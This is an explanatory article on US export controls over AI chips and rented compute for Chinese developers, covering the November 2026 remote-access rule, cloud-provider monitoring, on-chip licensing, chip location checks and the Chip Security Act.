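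A Chinese company could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about 153 days by renting a cluster of 757 H100s, without anyone needing a licence. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. That figure leaves out the experiments that came before the final run, and the largest training runs have grown since V3 came out in December 2024.

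The rule caps the capacity a customer can use at one time, whatever the length of the contract. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day puts its provider over the threshold, but one that rents 757 for a year does not, even though it gets 276 times as many chip-hours. To cap total use, BIS would need a limit in FLOP, like the one Avellar and Grunewald discuss, and far more record-keeping to add up each customer's use over time.

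A customer can also rent from several unconnected providers. Each would see a rental below the threshold and have no reason to know about the others. The customer could train a different model at each site. Training one model across all the sites would be slower, because they would have to exchange data over ordinary networks, and BIS might then argue that the sites were linked.

Splitting rentals is much less useful on a national scale. To replace the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China rents abroad, Chinese companies would need nearly 1,600 separate data centres, each just below the threshold. The rule should greatly reduce China's total rented capacity if BIS can enforce it and grants few licences. Individual companies could still rent enough compute for a moderately large training run.

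### The exemption for recommender systems

The November rule requires no licence for computing power that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines this as a system "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. BIS considers that the recommenders of online retailers and social media companies do not pose the same threat to national security as other advanced AI.

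The exemption makes commercial sense because Chinese shopping and video companies have hundreds of millions of users, and their recommendation systems need a lot of computing power for work that has little to do with weapons or espionage. Without the exemption, BIS would have to process a licence application for each of these services.

BIS needs to know the customer's identity and the number of chips to apply the threshold, but to apply the exemption it also needs to know what the chips compute. This part of the access restriction therefore depends on verifying how the chips are used. The evidence is a report filed online by the exporter, which does not run the chips and has to rely on what the data centre and the customer tell it.

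Suppose a Chinese video company rents 5,000 H100s in Thailand and reports them as a recommender system. Its viewers are most active in the evening, and for 30 per cent of the hours in a year it secretly uses the chips to train a language model. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those hours give it about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice what it could get in a year from a full-time rental just below the threshold. This would break the rule, because the use is no longer exclusive, but the report to BIS would look the same as an honest one.

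The data centre's operator might not notice either, because heavy training on these chips would be normal. A recommender is also a neural network, and its owner has to keep training it as tastes and products change. To enforce the exemption, an inspector would have to distinguish training a recommender from training a language model, either by examining the software or by relying on signs such as power draw and network traffic.

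### What a cloud provider can see, record and cut off

Cloud providers are better placed than chip exporters to check how customers use chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that governments should give providers formal duties to keep records, verify what customers report and act against customers who break the rules. They think providers could do much of this without reading confidential data, because they could use information they mostly have already to work out how much computing power a job used and whether it was probably training or inference.

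| What the provider has | What it can learn | What it may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, payment details and ownership documents | Who is paying for the chips | Whether that customer is acting for someone else |
| Bills for chips and hours | The most computing the customer could have done there | How efficiently the software ran, and what the customer did elsewhere |
| Power draw and network traffic | When the chips were busy, and clues to the kind of job | What the model is for |
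| Amount of data stored | Whether the customer's use is unusually large | What the data contains |

A provider can use its billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or about 5.1 × 10²⁴ with 8-bit numbers, even if they run at full speed the whole time. The provider can therefore be sure that the customer did not do 10²⁵ FLOP of training on its machines that month. It can't rule out that the customer did the rest at another provider. Only a regulator that collected records from all providers could add up the total.

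How much a provider can see also depends on the service it sells. If customers use the provider's own AI tools, the provider can record every request. If they rent whole servers (bare-metal rental), they install their own software and can encrypt their data, so the provider can do little more than take measurements from outside. Steptoe notes that BIS's reading of the 2023 control raises questions about bare-metal servers rented to Chinese users, who may be the machines' only users.

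In a KYC check, a provider can ask for company registrations and owners' names, but a customer can hide its backers by creating a company in a country that does not publish owners' names. The customer may also resell its capacity. A single check when the customer signs the contract is therefore not enough for a rule that covers indirect access.

Governments can collect some evidence that does not come from the provider's customers. The Vanguard USA article reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Comparing the two could expose missing chips. A site that had imported 5,000 H100s should draw about six megawatts when they are busy. If it never drew more than 2.5 megawatts, about 3,000 of the chips would be idle or somewhere else. These figures would help detect smuggling, but they wouldn't reveal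 who was renting the remaining chips.

Under the November rule, the United States will get a similar inventory for some sites. Data centres in Malaysia and the four other newly controlled countries can receive chips without the new country-based licence if they belong to a company headquartered in the United States. For these shipments, National Law Review reports, the supplier must tell BIS each month what it shipped, the number of units, their TPP, their destination and the parties' ultimate parent companies.

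If a provider finds a violation, it can cut the customer off at once. The customer loses access to the machines but keeps whatever it has already downloaded, which may include a saved copy of a partly trained model. It can then continue training the model on other chips if it can find them.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's 2025 reviews of its work for Israel's defence ministry show how this works in practice, although they concerned the company's own terms of service and not export law. In May, Microsoft announced that its first review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken those terms. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft then opened a second review.

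Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, published the findings on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). He wrote that the company had examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and staff messages, but had not looked at the customer's content, because of its privacy commitments. The records contained evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

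Microsoft does not allow customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It disabled specific subscriptions belonging to Israel's Ministry of Defense, including cloud storage and AI services. It did not end all its business with Israel, and Microsoft president Brad Smith wrote that the decision would not affect the company's cybersecurity work there.

Microsoft billed for the stored data and the use of AI services, so it could have measured both at any time. It learned their alleged purpose from journalists. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not get because of its commitments to customers. Microsoft could also search emails and messages its staff had exchanged about the account, an advantage many providers lack. A company that only rents out bare-metal servers would have fewer such records.

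The decision came 50 days after the first article. Davies and Abraham reported in The Guardian's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) that the unit seemed to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that article. Their intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

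## Permissions enforced by the chip itself

A cloud provider can cut off a customer because it still holds the chips, but neither a seller nor the office that licensed the sale can cut off a buyer. After delivery, the buyer can resell the chips, move them to another country or connect them into a larger cluster, and they will run just as well. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reported that there was no way to find out where an exported chip was or who owned it.

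The law still applies to a resold chip but is harder to enforce. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know of its plans. Foreign resellers are liable under US law, but to investigate them, US officials need company records and perhaps site visits, which require a foreign government's help. Inspections can also fail. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the smugglers shipped the real servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working copies with serial-number stickers. They also allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

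With an on-chip licence, the chip checks for permission to run and slows down or stops without it. The owner has to keep renewing the permission, so the regulator can refuse to renew it long after the sale. A smuggled chip would lose most of its value if its new owner could not renew the permission.

### Offline licensing

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal design for such a licence, based on an idea outlined in two earlier reports. The system is called offline licensing because the chip needs no live connection to the regulator. An owner could request licences by email and load them onto chips that have no internet access.

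Each licence is a small file with three entries: the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the regulator should have. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the hardware, holds a matching public key that can check a signature but not produce one. The chip then follows this procedure:

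1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and runs normally.
4. It subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence, and if it finds none, it refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.

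The identity number stops an owner from running thousands of chips on one licence, and the serial number stops the owner from loading the same licence twice.

Petrie chose clock cycles because they roughly measure how long a chip has been in use, but they do not show whether it was training a model or running one. Offline licensing therefore restricts access, though an offline licence expires, unlike an export licence.

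### How licence length delays a refusal

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.8 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100, it would last:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 556,000 seconds, or 6.4 days

If the regulator refuses to renew a chip's licence, the chip still runs until it has used up its allowance. Suppose a company with 10,000 H100s loads 30-day licences on 1 June and starts a forbidden training run the same day. The regulator finds out the next morning and refuses all renewals, but the chips keep working until 1 July. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, so the refusal comes too late. With seven-day licences, the chips would stop on 8 June after about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

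Spare licences make the delay longer. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance, so an honest operator will want a few licences in reserve. But a company with five unused monthly licences for each chip could keep running them for an extra 150 days. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only to chips that can prove they have used the old ones. Alternatively, each time the chip starts, it could generate a new request that the regulator must sign. The operator would then have no licences to stockpile, but would depend on the regulator's answer at every restart.

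The hardware may also limit how short a licence can be. The safest place to record used licences is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but nobody can restore. Petrie guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 60 spare fuses and a five-year working life can accept only one licence a month.

### Security, old chips and keys

Petrie thought that a firmware update could bring offline licensing to existing chips within a year. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security features: the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and it can refuse to return to an older version. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100's protection against old firmware is probably not secure enough and that offline licensing could require new chips. If even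 one firmware release had a flaw, an owner could exploit it indefinitely by never installing the fix.

Someone with physical access could also tamper with the wires that carry the cycle count. Petrie accepts this, but argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles are a reasonable defence against a company that wants a large cluster quickly, but a weaker one against a government, which could pay for the equipment and take its time.

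Chips already sold would need the update too, and their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. That might persuade a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but it wouldn't persuade smugglers, who have no warranty and don't apply for licences. The hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken to China would keep working.

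The keys are another weak point. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could produce valid licences for every chip, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two-thirds of an approved group. The manufacturer's key is just as sensitive, because a thief could use it to approve firmware without the lock. Petrie would let manufacturers deliver the licences but not decide who gets them, since they have a commercial interest in the decision.

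Sharing the keys among several countries would also resolve a political problem. If the United States held the only key, it could shut down an ally's data centres by not renewing their licences.

### The dispute over off switches

China raised a similar fear in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, the regulator demanded documents about an alleged back door, a hidden way to access the chip that could let someone shut it off remotely.

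Nvidia denied that any such switch existed and argued in its public reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that built-in switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government access through a stored key. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip. Nvidia also compared an off switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

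Nvidia's argument is strongest against a secret switch that someone can trigger over a network. Offline licensing needs no trigger, because the chip stops when no new licence arrives. It doesn't need secrecy either, so its design could be public and outside researchers could test it. But the parking-brake comparison still applies, since someone other than the owner decides whether the machine runs. An attacker who disabled the licensing office for long enough could halt every chip that depended on it. Longer licences would give the office more time to recover, but a forbidden training run would also have more time to finish.

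### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check only tests where the chip is and lets it keep running. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its own private key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new, the chip could not have prepared its answer in advance.

The server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, and the signal has to go there and back:

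maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be on the Chinese mainland or on the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A reply after 20 milliseconds raises the limit to 3,000 kilometres, which is far enough to include part of southern China. But this doesn't show that the chip is there. It may still be in Malaysia, since signals travel about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum and network equipment adds delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a verifier can narrow down the area by combining measurements from several landmarks.

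Someone trying to cheat can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. However, a verifier that wants a more precise estimate may calculate distance from typical internet delays, which are longer than the minimum set by the speed of light. A chip on a fast private line would then seem closer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify its timings. Someone who extracted a chip's private key could also have a computer in Singapore reply in place of a chip in China.

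The method is cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or at most about $12.5 million a year in total. It also reports a successful demonstration on H100s that used Google's cloud servers as landmarks.

The main gap is that a chip can respond only once someone has installed it and connected it to a network. According to Transformer, smugglers usually divert chips in transit. The verifier can notice that these chips are missing only if it has a register of every chip sold and where it should be, and if owners are required to connect their chips. For chips that can't sign a reply, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate.

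A successful location check shows only that a particular chip was within a certain distance at a certain moment, not who was using it or what it was computing. An H100 in Malaysia would pass every check while training a model for a Chinese customer over the network.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has software, now named Fleet Intelligence, that it says can verify where its chips are. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health of data centres. By early November 2026 Nvidia required it of new cloud partners in South-East Asia, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), citing Bloomberg. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software from all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

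TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is at most a few per cent of the world's AI chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

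The software runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to Nvidia. Nvidia says the chip signs a record of its own configuration, and an Nvidia service compares this record with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This check works only on the company's newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It does not work on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, so it could not verify the identity of the chips in the $160 million smuggling case.

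Exame cites a Reuters report that delays in signals to Nvidia's servers could show which country a chip was in, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

Fleet Intelligence can only read data and cannot change how a chip works. It could help reveal a missing chip, but any penalty would have to come from Nvidia or BIS. In its 2025 reply to China, Nvidia contrasted off switches with optional software that the user controls, but the tracking software is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds.

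### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's text requires a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits, and lets the Commerce Department choose. This is looser than the location verification requirement described in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

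ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the commerce secretary could waive some of its requirements. The Commerce Department would have a year to impose the bill's mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original version. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because periodic ones would give owners time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case supports the concern.

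The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. However, it now requires foreign customers to use tracking software, which makes it hard to argue that tracking newer chips is infeasible.

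On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, he was the last legislator whose approval it needed. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland describes the expected requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the department could still require something weaker than signal-delay checks.

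### Limits on linking chips

A chip could also restrict which other chips it works with. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses a "fixed set" design, in which a chip would have fast connections only to a fixed group. For instance, 64 chips might leave the factory as a set, and each would identify the other 63 by their cryptographic keys and communicate only slowly with anything else.

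The owner could still run most models, since one copy may need only a few dozen chips. Training a very large model across hundreds of sets of chips would be slow because data would have to pass between the sets. The limit would make large-scale training harder without anyone inspecting the work.

How much harder a fixed set of chips makes training large models depends on the speed of the connections outside the set. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s despite their slower links. A fixed set could impose a much stricter limit than the H800's, but developers would have a strong reason to find training methods that exchange less data. The limit would not affect models small enough to train within one set. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 64 H100s can perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, far more than AlphaFold 2 needed.

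Press reports in March 2026 described a draft US export rule that would have subjected small orders to monitoring and barred the buyers from linking the chips into clusters. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have qualified for faster approval, while buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to accept on-site inspections. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, and CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* quotes an official who called the discussions preliminary. None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule would put a limit inside the chip.

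### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious proposal would have the hardware enforce rules about use as well as access. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government research funding agency ARIA, calls these systems flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, the guarantee processor, which would monitor the chip's instructions and data transfers and enforce agreed limits.

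*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists rules that such a system might enforce, including limits on FLOP and training dataset size, and checks on a model's design. In the earlier example, a company's export licence forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Offline licensing could enforce this only by stopping all the company's chips, including any that serve customers. A guarantee processor could stop the training run at the limit and let the other work continue.

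To do this, the processor would have to distinguish training from inference and attach a running total of FLOP to every checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model). Otherwise the company could stop training at 9 × 10²³ FLOP and load the checkpoint as a new job, and the count would restart from zero.

The processor would also see everything the chip computes, so a rival government would reasonably suspect that it was being used for spying. The proposal therefore says the processor should prove that the chip followed the rules without revealing the data or the model. Both governments would still have to inspect the design and verify that the manufactured chips match it.

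*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that strong guarantees would make location checks unnecessary, because the chip would enforce the rules wherever it was. Such guarantees would depend on an enclosure that can withstand a well-funded attacker with unlimited time alone with the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described flexHEGs as conceptual in 2025 and recommended working on offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel.

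Baker and colleagues consider sealing whole servers in a similar way and combining this with offline licensing, so that undeclared servers would stop working. Older chips would again be a problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes ways to retrofit existing hardware, but only chips whose owners hand them over can be retrofitted, so a government would still have to search for the rest.

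## Whether new restrictions stop work already under way

A new export rule doesn't switch off AI chips already in use, because today's chips don't need a renewable licence to run. To interrupt work already under way, someone has to disconnect the machines, withhold the saved files or persuade the developer to stop. A cloud provider can cut off a renter in minutes, but the US government has no practical way to stop work on chips that a Chinese company owns and keeps in China.

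### Chips already installed

A ban on chip exports reduces deliveries but leaves the existing stock alone, apart from the chips that fail or that their owners retire:

next year's stock = this year's stock × share still working + new supply

To illustrate with assumed figures, take a country that has a stock of 100, retires 15 per cent of it each year and would normally receive another 90:

without a ban: 100 × 0.85 + 90 = 175

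with a complete ban: 100 × 0.85 + 0 = 85

A year into the ban, the country has about half the chips it would have had without it, but still has 85 per cent of the chips it started with. Most jobs that ran on the original stock could still run on what remains. Even if the ban held perfectly, the stock would take a little over four years to fall by half.

A leaky ban might not shrink the stock, which falls only when total supply drops below the 15 that retire. If smugglers and domestic factories together supplied 30, the stock would grow to 115. The normal supply of 90 is proportionally lower than that implied by the Institute for Progress's forecast that China's total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. With 15 per cent retired, that growth would take about 4.9 million of new supply, more than the whole existing stock.

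An export ban mainly limits the size of future clusters. The owner of installed chips can stop a job running on them, and so can the government of the country where the chips are, by ordering a shutdown or cutting the power. A regulator in another country would need something like an on-chip licence that expires.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the October 2023 rule

DeepSeek's V3 shows what installed chips can do after a rule changes. In its technical report on the model, DeepSeek says that it used a cluster of 2,048 H800s and 2.788 million chip-hours, which gives the length of the run:

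2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which ended legal sales of the H800 to China, appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October 2023. DeepSeek released V3 14 months later, in December 2024. Training took only two months, so it almost certainly began well after the rule came out. The rule therefore had no V3 run to interrupt, but it failed to prevent a new one on a type of chip it had already banned from sale.

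The technical report doesn't give the date DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia sold the H800 in China until the rule ended those sales, so the simplest explanation is that DeepSeek, or a company that supplied it, bought them legally before then. If the chips arrived later without a licence, V3 would be evidence of poor enforcement rather than of bans leaving old stock in use.

ChinaTalk estimates that Nvidia had delivered 116,000 H800s to Chinese customers, and the cluster used fewer than one in fifty of them. The rest could have supported more than 50 runs of the same size at once, if their owners had been willing to combine them.

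### What the November 2026 rule does to existing rentals

Rented chips are easier to take away because the user doesn't hold them. Oracle, an American cloud company, cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. BIS had not yet announced its rule on remote access. But US officials can't disconnect a customer in Malaysia themselves, so they have to get the data centre's operator or the Malaysian government to do it.

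The November rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but a data centre that was already giving Chinese companies a "significant volume of compute power" must get a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

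For example, a provider in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, that was renting 5,000 H100s to a Chinese developer on 18 November can keep serving that developer while it seeks a licence. If a neighbouring provider rents the same number to a Japanese company and on 20 November wants to rent them to a Chinese one instead, it needs a licence before it starts. The chips stay in the same racks, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country.

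The 90 days apply only to the service. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe the wording, anyone who knowingly ships advanced chips to a data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence now. The Johor provider could therefore keep its existing cluster running for its Chinese customer through December but couldn't add to it without permission. WilmerHale explain that, under a separate allowance, shipments already on their way on the publication date can proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days, by 19 December.

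Press coverage has sometimes blurred these dates. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Business Times the week after the rule took effect, still called the clampdown on data centres "soon-to-come". New shipments and new uses have needed licences since 19 November, and only existing services have until 17 February.

### A training run that fits inside the 90 days

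A 90-day training run that began on 19 November would end on 17 February, just as the period closes. If the customer already had 10,000 H100s at the site and they reached 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform:

10,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A repeat of DeepSeek's 57-day run would finish by 15 January, with a month left. Neither run would need to have started before the rule, because the rule covers the data centre's service, not individual jobs. A developer with an existing rental could finish one model in December and probably start another the next day.

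For a rule meant to slow Chinese developers, 90 days is long compared with the training runs it is supposed to prevent. BIS may have had good reasons for allowing this time. An immediate cut-off would have interrupted ordinary business services as well as training, and data centres need time to find out who owns their customers.

The deadline could also cause trouble for operators that BIS would approve. Licence decisions already take months. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred applications a year, and the agency has published no factors for judging them. An operator that applied in the first week could still have no answer by 17 February.

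### What happens after the deadline

An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule, as quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale note that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift, so it is unclear whether continuing the service after February would itself be illegal or would only put the operator's future chip supply at risk. BIS also hasn't defined "significant volume", though WilmerHale think it probably means the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s.

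If the only penalty is losing the supply of new chips, its effect depends on how much the operator needs them. A growing cloud company would take it seriously because its customers will want the next generation of hardware, but an operator with a full building and a long contract might not. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand for five to seven years. At the assumed retirement rate of 15 per cent a year, a cluster that received no replacements would still have 44 per cent of its chips after five years, although they would be badly out of date.

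The operator would also have to weigh the income it would lose by complying. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. An operator in that position would have a strong incentive to look for a licence or an exemption before disconnecting anyone. The exemption for recommender systems is an obvious candidate, because short-video platforms rely on such systems.

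BIS has made applying for a licence riskier by claiming that its 2023 control already covered some of these rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls the position retroactive. If an operator whose main customer is Chinese applies for permission to continue, the application could give BIS evidence of what the agency considers a past violation.

The agency's older guidance on cloud computing makes this claim harder to defend. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) dates that guidance to January 2009 and reports that BIS reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS could answer that the 2023 control came later and restricts the delivery of chips, not the service. But the Carnegie Endowment still described the rentals as "perfectly legal" in May 2026, so a court might reasonably question whether a Malaysian operator could have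 known otherwise.

### Buying and renting ahead of a rule

Companies that expect a restriction have a reason to stock up before it arrives. In November 2026, a scandal over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed made a crackdown look likely. Chinese AI companies then tried to rent Nvidia capacity outside China, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, a Reuters report published by The Business Times. Some contacted data centres about reserving capacity, and a major Chinese cloud provider discussed internally whether to do the same. Two of the people said traders in China had started stockpiling restricted chips.

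These companies expected the threat to come from Congress. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate had not acted on it. BIS announced its own rule about a week after the scandal broke, which left little time to complete large deals.

Stockpiling chips before a rule takes effect is more useful than reserving rented capacity. A chip that a trader has already brought into China will probably work for years. A company that reserves capacity has only a contract, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer emphasise that the November rule has no "grandfather" clause to protect existing customers beyond the 90 days. A reservation for chips that the provider hadn't yet switched on may not qualify for those 90 days, since the provider was not "already providing" anything.

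Early signs suggest that providers expected to lose Chinese customers. Ronit Jain, who runs the start-up Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian cloud companies were trying to sell their excess capacity to American buyers. His company's index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 about four weeks later. But this is weak evidence about the rule, because prices had already started to fall in October and Jain's company is building an exchange for computing capacity.

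The effect on future clusters is clearer. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that bankers are reassessing plans to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based company that was going to provide computing power to ByteDance. If the bankers withdraw, the cluster ByteDance was expecting won't be built, though no job already running will stop.

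### How much China rents, and the months of lead gained

ChinaTalk estimated in November that about a fifth of China's compute was rented, down from more than a third in April. The November estimate comes from a new model, so the drop doesn't show that Chinese companies started renting less. In fact, ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data shows that sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

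Rented chips matter more for training than their overall share suggests, because they tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models.

Cutting off access to rented chips also reduces a country's capacity much faster than an export ban does. If 20 of the 100 units in the earlier illustration were rented, providers could cut off all 20 in a day, while chip retirements under an export ban would take a year to remove 15. The providers could then rent the chips to someone else.

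Three data centres in Johor, two run by DayOne and one by Bridge Data Centres, hold about 94 per cent of the foreign capacity that Epoch has linked to Chinese tenants. This should make enforcement easier, since officials could reach most of the known capacity by dealing with two operators. Epoch's count would miss smaller or better-disguised rentals.

ChinaTalk estimates how long the rule could delay China, measured as the extra time Chinese companies need to reach a given amount of installed compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. If they would have reached some level in March and now reach it in June, the delay is three months. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028.

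To gain the six months claimed in the article's headline, the rule would have to stop between 50 and 60 per cent of China's rented compute, provided that the gain stays roughly proportional to the share stopped. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this share is the largest unknown and accounts for about half the spread in the results. It depends on how many licences BIS grants, how widely BIS applies the recommender exemption and how much capacity leaks through intermediaries. ChinaTalk also doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule now that Nvidia's board has reinstated Huang under pressure from President Trump.

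The Wall Street Journal story reports that some Chinese companies are also exploring replacements in US and European data centres, through local companies with no obvious Chinese ties. Industry insiders consider this risky and doubt that the Chinese companies will find clusters large enough to train new models. The rule would still cover the European route if the provider knew who was behind the customer, but it does not currently cover the American route.

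Six months is therefore plausible if BIS enforces the rule fairly strictly, but it is a forecast about compute in 2028. ChinaTalk expects the gap in model ability to be smaller because of distillation and the possible theft of weights. The estimate doesn't mean that any Chinese developer had to stop work in November 2026.

### A run that can resume from a checkpoint

Developers save checkpoints throughout a long training run because chips fail and software crashes. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights, the running averages that the training software uses to calculate the next adjustments to those weights, and a record of how much of the data has been processed. After a failure, the developer loads the latest checkpoint and continues. If a computing provider cuts the developer off, the developer can use the same files to continue elsewhere, losing only the work done since the last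 checkpoint.

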